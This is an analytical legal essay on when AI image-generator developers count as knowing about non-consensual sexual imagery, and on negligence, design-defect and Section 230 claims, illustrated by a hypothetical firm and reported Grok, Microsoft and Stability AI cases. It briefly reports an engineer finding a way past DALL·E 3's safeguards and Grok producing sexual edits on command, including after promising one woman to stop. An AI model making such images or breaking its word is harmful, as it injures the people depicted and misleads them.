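A company has actual knowledge of a fact if it is aware of the fact, and constructive knowledge if it is unaware but should have found out. Suppose Fernhill, the invented company with the image editor, asks users to email complaints to an address that nobody checks. Fernhill has no actual knowledge of what the complaints contain, but a court could well decide that a reasonable company would have read them.

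Wilful blindness is harder to prove than constructive knowledge, and the law often treats it as equal to actual knowledge. The leading American case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court decision about deep fryers. SEB held a U.S. patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one there and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't mention that the fryer was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to Sunbeam, which resold them in the United States.

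SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent. The Court held that this claim required knowledge of the infringement, and there was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. But the Court ruled that wilful blindness was enough, and set out a test with two parts:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
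2. The defendant must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha met both requirements. It had copied a successful product, and its president knew that goods made for overseas markets usually carry no U.S. patent markings. It also kept the copying from the lawyer, and the Court could think of no reason for this except that Pentalpha wanted to be able to deny knowledge later.

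The lower court had used a looser test, which required only that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and because being indifferent to a fact is different from actively avoiding it. Almost every developer of an image generator knows of some risk that users will make prohibited pictures, but that knowledge alone amounts to recklessness at most.

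Suppose a quick trial at Fernhill suggests that most sexual edits of uploaded photos get through. If management believes the result and cancels the full evaluation so that no figures will exist, it meets both parts of the legal test. If it cancels only to save time, it may be reckless, but it has not tried to avoid finding out. If it sincerely believes that the trial was faulty and the safeguard works, it does not meet the first part, however careless that belief is. A claimant would then have to rely on constructive knowledge.

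Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it. He reasoned that someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because a jury can often infer actual knowledge of a fact from a person's attempts to avoid confirming it. The majority replied that the doctrine was well established in criminal law, where nearly every federal appeals court had adopted it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the decision's standard could apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

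Knowledge may be easier to prove in states that follow the Model Penal Code, because the Code's high-probability test doesn't require any deliberate steps.

### General and specific knowledge

A developer can also know about a capability, about misuse in general, or about a specific case. Fernhill's engineers may know that the model can draw a realistic nude adult because they trained it to, which is knowledge of a capability. If they then read in the news that users are using the editor to undress classmates in photos, Fernhill has general knowledge of misuse. It has specific knowledge only when it learns of a particular picture, victim or user, for example when a woman writes that someone has made a sexual picture of her and gives its web address.

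Specific knowledge usually comes too late to stop the first picture. It matters more for what the developer does afterwards, such as whether it removes the picture and closes the account. Before a picture exists, a developer can usually have only general knowledge, though that can amount to practical certainty, as with Fernhill's 1% miss rate.

The Supreme Court touched on general knowledge in *Global-Tech*, when it recalled its 2005 decision about Grokster and StreamCast, two companies whose software let people share files. It had found ample evidence that both were fully aware, "in the ordinary sense of the term", that people routinely used the software to infringe copyright. Nobody had to show that the companies knew a particular song was being copied. But the 2005 decision based liability on "purposeful, culpable expression and conduct", which goes beyond knowledge. It therefore supports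 treating awareness of routine misuse as real knowledge, but not as enough for liability.

### How a company comes to know something

Because a company has no mind of its own, the law generally treats what an employee learns within the scope of the job as the company's knowledge. If a tester at Fernhill measures a miss rate as part of the job, Fernhill counts as knowing it, even if the founders never read the report.

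Under a more disputed theory, a company knows the sum of what its employees know. An American appeals court approved this theory in *United States v. Bank of New England* (Bownes, 1987), a case about cash withdrawals. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no report. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule.

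The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among departments and should not be able to plead innocence because no single person had put the information together.

The theory could apply to Fernhill if its testing team knows that the safeguard is weak on uploaded photos, its product team knows that uploads are about to become much easier, and its support team knows that people have begun to complain. No employee would know all three facts, but the theory would attribute all three to Fernhill. The bank's objection seems strongest here, because nobody at the company may ever have put the facts together.

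The case is also weaker support for the theory than it first appears. There was evidence that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report because the customer was "a good customer", so the jury could have attributed that teller's knowledge to the bank without combining what different employees knew. Besides knowledge, the crime required a wilful failure to report. The judge said that jurors could find the bank's failure wilful if an employee had acted wilfully or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference", and told them to consider how it trained staff, checked compliance and responded to new information. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted the two head tellers and the customer.

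The court also allowed the jury to use the bank's later conduct as evidence of its earlier state of mind. Investigators told the bank in August 1984 that the withdrawals were reportable, but it filed nothing until May 1985, after a grand jury had demanded its records. The rule about employees doesn't settle whether a company knows something that only its software has recorded. If a classifier gives a picture a high score for nudity and no person sees the score, it is uncertain whether the company knows about that picture, though it is much clearer that the company knows once a human reviewer opens it.

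### System cards

A developer's system card is among the easiest evidence to use, because the company wrote it and it has a publication date. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 reports a 1.09% rate of prohibited pictures on difficult requests, which proves that OpenAI knew by September 2026 that its safeguards sometimes failed. Some employees must have known earlier, because the tests came before the card.

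The card gives no separate rate for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), so it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew how often the generator produces it. It also doesn't prove that OpenAI knew about any particular picture or that the company was careless. Measuring and publishing a low rate may help a developer show that it took the problem seriously.

Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image gives no safety results, so an outsider can't tell from it what Google knew. But the people who ran the tests presumably saw the results, and a lawsuit could force the company to hand them over. A company that publishes little may therefore know as much as one that publishes a lot.

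System cards can also affect what other companies should know. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 card for DALL·E 3 that innocent requests to early versions sometimes produced suggestive pictures. Any business that built a product on the model could read that, so if its product later did the same, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it.

### Shane Jones's warnings to Microsoft

Microsoft was one such business. In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering lead at the company, found what Jones believed was a way past DALL·E 3's safeguards. By Jones's account, reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024), Microsoft first advised Jones to take the findings to OpenAI. Jones did so, then posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, but deleted it after a manager said Microsoft's lawyers demanded its removal.

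In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X. Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general that "Microsoft was aware of these vulnerabilities and the potential for abuse", according to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt*. Microsoft replied that the techniques Jones had reported did not get past its safety filters, according to TechRound's *Microsoft engineer raises concerns over AI image generators security*. Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues* reports that Microsoft also said it had found no evidence that its Designer tool had made the pictures, but updated the tool's safeguards.

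In March Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, and to Microsoft's board. Jones's main complaint was now that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator based on DALL·E 3, sometimes added harmful content that nobody had requested, such as a sexualised woman in a picture of a car accident. The letter to the FTC said that Microsoft had refused repeated requests to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. WHDH's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive* adds that Jones criticised Microsoft for marketing the tool as safe, even for children, despite known risks. Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's work in testing its technology and had recommended using its internal reporting channels.

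Microsoft's replies prove that it received the warnings. It hardly matters whether testing the generator was part of Jones's job, because the reports reached managers and, by Jones's account, lawyers, whose jobs included handling such reports.

But a developer can know about a warning without knowing that it is correct. Microsoft and Jones disagreed about whether the December techniques worked against Microsoft's filters. If Microsoft checked and sincerely concluded that they did not, it had neither actual knowledge of that weakness nor the belief that wilful blindness requires. Records of the check would be the best evidence either way. Microsoft would find it harder to answer the March complaint this way, because it could have tested that complaint within minutes by asking for ordinary pictures and looking at the results.

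The deleted post is weak evidence of wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding learning a fact, because having a post removed keeps the fact from other people. If anything, the demand to delete it would help to prove actual knowledge, because it would mean that Microsoft's lawyers knew what the post said.

Jones also said that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems, although both products used DALL·E 3. If that is right, Microsoft could have known that better protection was possible. That would matter more for negligence than for proving what Microsoft knew about misuse.

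### Warnings about Grok

The evidence about xAI begins shortly before it released Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, in August 2025. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's “Grok Imagine”* (2025) quotes an xAI employee, Mati Roy, who wrote on X that the tool's videos "have a spicy mode that can do nudity". In another post, Roy wrote that the feature would be able to create realistic videos of humans. NBC News had reported on the first post by 30 July, five days before the release, and the post was later deleted.

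The posts show that at least one employee knew what the tool could do before the public had it. xAI could hardly have denied knowing this anyway, since users could select "Spicy" from a menu. The posts don't mention real people, and a realistic nude figure can be invented, so they are evidence of what the tool could do, not that anyone expected it to be misused. The deletion proves little without evidence of the reason for it.

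The letter itself is better evidence of what xAI could have foreseen. On 14 August the Consumer Federation, an American advocacy group, and fourteen other organisations wrote to state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the FTC. They cited The Verge's report of unrequested topless videos of Taylor Swift. In the coalition's test on 11 August, the tool didn't offer the spicy option for uploaded photos. But the groups warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, and that doing so would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

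More than four months later, users flooded X with sexualised edits of other people's photos. Most of them used Grok's account on X rather than the spicy option, but the harm was much as the groups had predicted. The letter therefore proves that informed outsiders could foresee the danger, but not that anyone at xAI foresaw it, because the groups did not send it to the company. To show actual knowledge, a claimant would need evidence that an employee had read the letter or the press reports it cited. The groups' statement that xAI was "knowingly facilitating" NCII was an accusation, not evidence of what xAI knew.

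The limit on uploaded photos may be better evidence of xAI's thinking than the letter is. Somebody at the company had decided to treat photos of real people differently, which suggests that they had thought of the risk. The limit could also have had another cause, such as a technical problem or a plan to add the feature later. Internal messages about the decision would show which explanation is right.

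The Consumer Federation wrote again on 5 January 2026, during the surge. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, contrasts the earlier app, which "included friction for using real photos", with Grok's account on X, which undressed people on command. Winters, who directs the federation's work on AI and privacy, blames "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at xAI. The August letter supports "foreseeable". "Purposeful" is harder to support. xAI clearly chose to offer easy editing, but that doesn't show it wanted people to abuse the feature. Winters also complains that Elon Musk treated the matter as a joke. Musk's bikini picture of himself shows that the head of the company knew about this kind of edit by 31 December, but not that he knew how many people had been edited without their consent.

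Soon afterwards, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI. The law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that they described some of Grok's behaviour as "a feature, not a bug" and referred to thousands of pictures of children in minimal attire. The attorneys general had already met xAI to discuss its new measures, but were concerned that problems remained, including failures to act on requests to remove pictures from X. After this letter, xAI could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the reports.

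The removal requests could matter even more than the letter. In each one, someone would have identified a particular picture and reported that the person in it had not consented, which is specific knowledge if an employee read it. The attorneys general relied on reports and had not proved their allegations in court, so the requests and X's records of handling them would be much stronger evidence than the letter's summary.

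### SpaceX's warning to investors

After buying xAI, SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a company to tell investors about the main risks to its business. On 23 April, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported that SpaceX had warned in a draft prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive AI imagery. SpaceX publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 20 May.

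An amended version, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, names Grok's "Spicy" mode and states that such modes "present heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It acknowledges that third parties "have in the past used" the company's AI for improper purposes. It also says that SpaceX faces investigations and proposed class actions over allegations that people used its AI to create non-consensual explicit images and sexualised images of children, and that the company has already lost access to certain markets because of regulatory action.

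This is good evidence that SpaceX had general knowledge of the risk by the spring of 2026. The company would have difficulty denying that knowledge in court after telling investors that a mode carries heightened risks.

The filing proves less about the surge itself, because SpaceX did not own xAI in January and a warning written in May could reflect what everybody had learned since then. Lawyers also write risk statements broadly, partly because investors may sue over an omitted risk, and SpaceX refers to "allegations" without accepting that they are true. SpaceX adds that it may have no insight into, or control over, what third parties do with its technology, which is more convincing for pictures made through other companies' apps than for pictures that Grok's own account posts on X. The filing will therefore be most useful to people harmed after it, if SpaceX kept offering the mode without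 adequate safeguards.

### Before release, after notice and after a failed fix

Put in order, the public evidence about Grok becomes stronger with time.

| Stage | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, July 2025 | An employee's posts about nudity and realistic humans | Actual knowledge of a capability |
| After release, August 2025 | The Verge's report and the coalition's letter to regulators | Constructive knowledge of likely misuse; actual knowledge if staff read them |
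| After notice, January 2026 | Public pictures on X, followed by the restrictions of 9 and 14 January | Actual general knowledge, by 14 January at the latest |
| After an incomplete fix, from mid-January 2026 | Reuters' tests and questions to xAI, and the attorneys general's letter | Actual knowledge of reports that the fix had not fully worked |
| After the sale of xAI, spring 2026 | SpaceX's statements to investors | SpaceX's written acknowledgement of the risk |

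It is fairly certain that xAI knew of the problem by 14 January, when X announced its restriction on the Grok account in response. Internal documents might show that xAI knew earlier.

Once a company learns that its fix has failed, it can no longer say that it thought the problem was solved. In Pentalpha's case, too, the argument about wilful blindness concerned only the period before April 1998. Sunbeam then told Pentalpha about the lawsuit, so Pentalpha knew about the patent when it went on to sell the fryers to two more American retailers.

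A failed fix can also help the developer by showing that it tried. The Bank of New England did almost nothing for nine months after investigators contacted it, which made it look indifferent. X restricted the Grok account within about two weeks of the surge, but did not restrict Grok's app and website. That could look like a sincere but incomplete effort or a response to bad publicity, depending largely on what xAI's staff knew about the app and website at the time. The public evidence doesn't settle what they knew.

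The next table shows what each kind of knowledge can support, if the claimant or prosecutor also proves everything else that the law requires.

| What the developer knew | Liability it can support |
|---|---|
| That the model can draw prohibited pictures | Negligence, if misuse was foreseeable and the developer took too little care |
| That users are making such pictures (general knowledge) | Negligence, consumer-law claims and offences of recklessness; crimes of knowledge only if the offence does not require knowledge of a particular picture or person |
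| That a particular picture, victim or user exists (specific knowledge) | All of the above, claims for failing to act on a report, and crimes that require knowledge of a particular picture |
| Wilful blindness to any of these facts | Usually the same as actual knowledge of that fact |
| Nothing, but it should have found out (constructive knowledge) | Negligence and other civil claims with a "should have known" standard; not crimes that require actual knowledge |

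## Negligence and defective design

A person shown in a fake sexual picture can sue the user who generated it, but that user may be anonymous or have no money. Several people have therefore sued the developers as well, mostly for negligence and for selling a defective product. A negligence claim is about whether the developer was careless, while a product-liability claim is about whether the image generator was badly designed, which can be true even if nobody was careless.

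### A duty to strangers

Negligence has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a user of Fernhill's image editor makes a sexual picture of a colleague, and the colleague sues Fernhill. The colleague first has to show that Fernhill owed them a duty to take care.

American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. But the rule applies to people who did not create the danger, as California's Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Fernhill would argue that it only supplied a tool, and the colleague would reply that Fernhill's editor drew the picture. A South Carolina woman suing xAI as Jane Doe takes the same view as the colleague. Her *Class Action Complaint* (Rios, 2026) claims that xAI owes a duty of care to "individuals whose photographs it alters".

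The developer's knowledge matters here because a duty of care normally covers only foreseeable harm. For a duty to exist, Fernhill must have been able to foresee this kind of injury to this kind of victim, but it need not have known of the colleague. General knowledge of misuse is therefore enough for a duty of care, although it may not be enough for criminal liability.

A company can also take on a duty by offering protection. If Fernhill announces that it now blocks sexual edits but does so carelessly, it may be liable for negligent undertaking to people who relied on the announcement.

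### How much care is enough

Breach means taking less care than a reasonable developer would have taken. Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

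B < P × L

If a precaution would prevent only some of the accidents, only the loss it would prevent counts.

Suppose a check on uploaded photos would cost Fernhill $2 million a year and prevent 60% of injuries, each causing $50,000 in harm. When Fernhill releases the editor, it can foresee 10 injuries a year. The check would prevent six of them and avoid $300,000 in harm, so Fernhill isn't negligent if it leaves the check out. Complaints and press reports later show that it should expect 500 injuries a year. The check would now prevent 300 and avoid $15 million in harm, so leaving it out is negligent. Leaving it out becomes negligent once Fernhill can foresee 67 injuries a year, because the harm avoided would then exceed the cost of the check.

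The result would probably be the same if the complaints went to the mailbox nobody at Fernhill reads, because the legal test is what a reasonable company would have known.

False alarms add to the cost of a precaution. If the check also blocked a million harmless edits a year, each worth $5 to the user, its total cost would be $7 million, and it would have to prevent at least 234 injuries to justify that cost.

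The formula applies separately to each further precaution. With the check in place, 200 injuries a year would remain. A second check that cost $8 million and prevented half of those would avoid only $5 million in harm. Fernhill could leave it out without being negligent, even though it knew that about 200 people a year would still be hurt. Proof that a developer knew its safeguards sometimes failed therefore does not by itself prove negligence. The claimant also has to identify a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it prevented.

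Juries seldom do this calculation, and humiliation has no market price to use in it. A company that does the calculation itself can also anger a jury. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank. There was evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable and decided against inexpensive fixes.

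### What other developers do

Jurors may find it easier to compare a developer with its competitors. Hand considered this kind of evidence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have heard the weather forecasts and taken shelter, but most tug owners did not supply radios. The court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A developer that does what its competitors do can therefore still be negligent. Doing less than they do is evidence of negligence, though not conclusive.

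Doe, who is suing xAI, alleges that filtered training data, testing by outside experts, prompt filters and output classifiers are standard in the industry, and that xAI didn't use them or didn't use them properly. Three Tennessee teenagers make similar allegations in a *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026), and add hash matching and the removal of reported pictures within 48 hours to the list of standard safeguards. Doe also quotes instructions that xAI published for Grok, under which the model has "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless told otherwise. xAI could argue that those instructions, written for a chat model, didn't govern edits to photos.

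Reuters' tests in January support the claim that xAI fell behind its competitors, since three rival chatbots declined every request while Grok granted most of them. But the industry's standard may have been lower than the complaints suggest. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. If xAI defends itself by pointing to its competitors, the plaintiffs can cite *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that a company can be negligent even when it follows industry custom.

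### Whether the safeguard would have helped

Doe alleges that if xAI had properly used any one of several safeguards, the deepfakes "would never have been created and posted to X". No safeguard is that reliable, but a civil claimant normally has to show only that the injury would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care.

If Fernhill's missing check would have prevented 60% of injuries, it would probably have prevented the colleague's. If it would have prevented only 40% of 500 injuries a year, it would still save $10 million at a cost of $2 million, so leaving it out would still be negligent. But each victim's picture would probably have been made even with the check. If courts applied the test strictly and had no other evidence, all 500 victims would lose their cases, although the check would have spared 200 of them.

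A filter is more likely to have stopped someone who made one plain request than someone who kept trying for hours. The developer's logs could show which of these the user did, and its own tests could show how often the filter stopped similar requests.

### When a user's crime breaks the chain

Even if the check would have stopped the picture, Fernhill can argue that the legal cause was the user's crime rather than its own carelessness. Courts have long accepted this argument for some crimes. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), petrol leaked from a derailed railway tank car and exploded when a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had started the fire on purpose, because a railway need not expect arson.

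A crime does not break the chain of causation if its likelihood is the reason the defendant should have taken precautions. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an intruder attacked and robbed a tenant in the hallway of an apartment building in Washington. The landlord knew that such crimes were increasing but had let the building's security lapse. A federal appeals court held the landlord liable.

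Developers filter sexual edits because some users will ask for them. A developer that knows users make these requests will struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. The same knowledge therefore supports both the duty of care and the causal link. A developer has a better argument if the crime was of a kind nobody expected, such as a user stealing an engineer's password and turning the filters off.

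However, foreseeable harm does not always create a duty of care. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of careful marketing to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The makers were several steps removed from the shootings, and the plaintiffs had not shown that more careful marketing would have made a difference. The developer of an open-weight model could argue that it is just as remote from what people do on their own computers. A hosted service can't easily argue this, because it receives each request and generates each image itself.

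### What counts as damage

Doe says that the picture of her in a bikini was public for three days and that more than a hundred people saw it. She alleges that she suffered panic and embarrassment and missed about five hours of work without pay.

Such injuries weaken many of these claims. American courts readily compensate physical injuries, but many allow damages for emotional distress alone only in limited situations, such as when the defendant's carelessness also put the claimant in physical danger. A developer could therefore be clearly careless and still owe no damages for negligence. Courts often limit product-liability claims in similar ways.

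Some statutes set the damages in advance. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, sued xAI and X in November 2026 over pictures that allegedly removed her hijab and showed her in bikinis and lingerie. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she relies partly on a California law that provides $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. That law covers sexually explicit material, so xAI could argue that it does not apply to the bikini pictures.

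Knowledge can also increase the damages. In California, a claimant can win punitive damages by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's rights or safety. Constructive knowledge is not enough, so a company that knew of the danger may owe far more than one that merely should have known.

### Defective design

Product liability is often called strict because the claimant need not prove carelessness. For designs, though, courts usually weigh risks against benefits, much as Hand did. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A developer can therefore be liable for a risk that it didn't know about but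 could have foreseen.

States have different tests for defective design. In New York, according to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, the claimant must prove that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in the injury, and the jury weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers. California is more favourable to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. California also lets bystanders sue, which matters because the person in the picture is often not a customer.

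Doe proposes several alternative designs for Grok. Besides the usual safeguards, xAI could have stopped Grok from posting deepfakes publicly, or let it delete its own posts when the person pictured complained. Neither change would require a classifier that recognises every prohibited picture, although Grok would still need a way to identify deepfakes. xAI itself had once sold what looks like a safer design. In August 2025, Grok Imagine did not offer its spicy option for uploaded photos, according to the Consumer Federation of America's test.

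The case against Stability AI depends on a similar comparison. The company filtered explicit material strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and loosened the filter after users complained. Annika Martin, a lawyer for the Tennessee plaintiffs, told NPR that Stability AI "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose not to, for the sake of profit. Stability AI replied that it has robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

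Version 2.0 proves that a stricter design was possible, but not that it was a reasonable alternative. It was worse at drawing people, which a jury could consider a serious drawback. In Gandikota and colleagues' test, it produced 48% fewer pictures with exposed body parts than version 1.4. If the same figure applied to abusive pictures, a claimant would narrowly fail to show that the stricter design would probably have prevented a particular one. Anyone with the weights could also have trained the model further to undo the filter. However, Stability AI could have combined the filter with other measures. The plaintiffs' complaint also concerns more recent models, for which the test figures are only a rough guide.

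### Whether a generator is a product

All this assumes that an image generator is a product. The *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible goods sold commercially. It also includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way, but not services. A developer can argue that its generator is a service, because customers receive only pictures made to order and no copy of the model.

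A developer can also argue that pictures are expression. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

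More recent courts have often separated the design of software from its content. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot app to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction helps Doe, because the lack of an output classifier is a matter of design. But another federal appeals court held in 2020 that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product. If a court took that view of Grok, the plaintiffs would lose their strict-liability claims but could still sue for negligence.

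### Warnings and repairs after release

A developer may learn of a danger only after release. Under the *Restatement*, a seller may then have to warn people if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, if it can identify people who are unaware of the risk and reach them with a warning they could act on, and if the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Warnings do little to prevent abusive images. A user who wants to make one already knows what the generator can do, and the developer can't warn every potential victim because it can't identify everyone whose photo might be uploaded. Warnings are more useful to businesses that build products on a model, because they can add their own filters. Instead of relying on warnings, the developer of a hosted generator can repair it or switch off the dangerous feature for everyone at once. If the developer learns of the danger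 and does neither, a victim can argue that continuing to offer the generator was itself negligent.

Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. Without this rule, developers might hesitate to make repairs because every repair would count as an admission. A court may still admit evidence of the measure for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

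Doe found the picture of herself on 3 January 2026, and X announced its restriction on editing photos of real people on 14 January. She can't use the restriction to prove that xAI was negligent on 3 January. But if xAI claimed that such a restriction was impossible at the time, she could use it to show that one was possible. The rule would not apply to somebody whose picture Grok made on 20 January, because the restriction came before that injury.

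Many courts don't apply the rule to tests and investigations, even those a company carried out after the injury. An internal report on why a safeguard failed may therefore be admissible even if the repair that followed is not.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a person defamed in a social media post usually can't sue the social network. But the protection does not cover information that the service helped create or develop, even "in part".

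A developer can argue that the user provided everything that made the picture illegal by choosing the victim, uploading the photo and asking for a sexual version. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the appeals court for the western states held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it only offers neutral tools. The developer can argue that an image generator is a neutral tool, like photo-editing software.

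Developers may also argue that a claim about missing filters is really a complaint about content moderation. Google and TikTok used this argument against a product-liability suit in 2025, according to MLex's *Google, TikTok say X Corp. decision supports dismissing US product-liability case* (2025). They relied on a recent appeals court decision about X, which let claims over X's tools for reporting abuse images proceed but blocked others.

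The plaintiffs reply that the picture did not exist until the model made it. The Tennessee teenagers call it "the model's own creation". Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint states, "A user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself." Grok also posted the pictures on X from its own account.

Section 230 may not protect platforms that offer generative AI, although Baldocchi writes that it does. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, describes the Tennessee suit as a possible test of the law's boundaries. Court rulings that protect companies using AI to moderate do not settle the question. In one case described by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Section 230 protected X although an AI system had allegedly chosen which account to suspend, but that system did not create a picture.

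The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument about pictures Grok made. The user supplied a clothed photo and the model added the sexual content, so xAI appears to have had a part in creating the picture. X's protection is stronger when a user downloads such a picture and reposts it, because X is then hosting something a user provided.

### The pending cases against developers

No ruling reported so far in these cases decides whether xAI or Stability AI is liable. Most concern which court should hear each case, whether to pause it and whether the plaintiffs can remain anonymous.

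Doe filed her class action in California on 23 January 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, it makes eleven claims, including negligence, defective design, defamation and invasion of privacy. By July there were four plaintiffs, one of them a man, as KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports. Three use X and found altered pictures of themselves there. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. Those pictures were not shared on X, so stopping Grok from posting deepfakes publicly would not have helped her.

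xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The judge refused both requests in September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In July the judge had already let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

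**The Tennessee suit.** The three teenagers sued xAI in March, also in California. Some of their thirteen claims use a federal law that lets victims of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) offences seek damages. To win those claims, the plaintiffs must prove that xAI committed such offences. In July two women from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined the suit, and the plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant.

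The woman from Wyoming, Jane Doe 4, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit pictures and videos from one photo of her, taken when she was about 11. If that is true, occasional misses by a good safeguard can't plausibly explain it, because at a miss rate of 1% he would have needed about 700,000 attempts. She also alleges that xAI sent the authorities only one report, which did not include the abusive pictures, and that it did not provide the stepfather's IP address despite repeated requests.

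The teenagers may have more trouble with causation, because they must show whose model made their pictures. In March they alleged that xAI had licensed Grok to companies that sold apps for making such material. The July complaint adds that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's tools. Both could be true if the app used more than one model. A California case from 1948, *Summers v. Tice*, might help them. Two hunters had fired carelessly in the claimant's direction, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, so the court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. But the teenagers would first have to show that both companies had been careless towards them.

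The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, also alleges that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM. Thiel reported links to CSAM in LAION-5B in December 2023, after the company had released those models, so the plaintiffs would need evidence of what it knew or should have known before then.

In another proposed class action in California, filed in August, the plaintiff alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create sexual pictures of people without their consent, including CSAM, and then trains Grok on them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If proved, this would be worse for xAI than an imperfect data filter, because the company itself would have been adding abusive pictures to the training data.

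Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued in New York on 15 January. She alleges that Grok kept making sexual pictures of her after promising to stop, including some that showed her as a child. Grok's promise alone would not show that any xAI employee knew of her objections. If staff did know, she could use her objections as evidence of the company's specific knowledge. Most victims don't have such evidence before the first picture appears.

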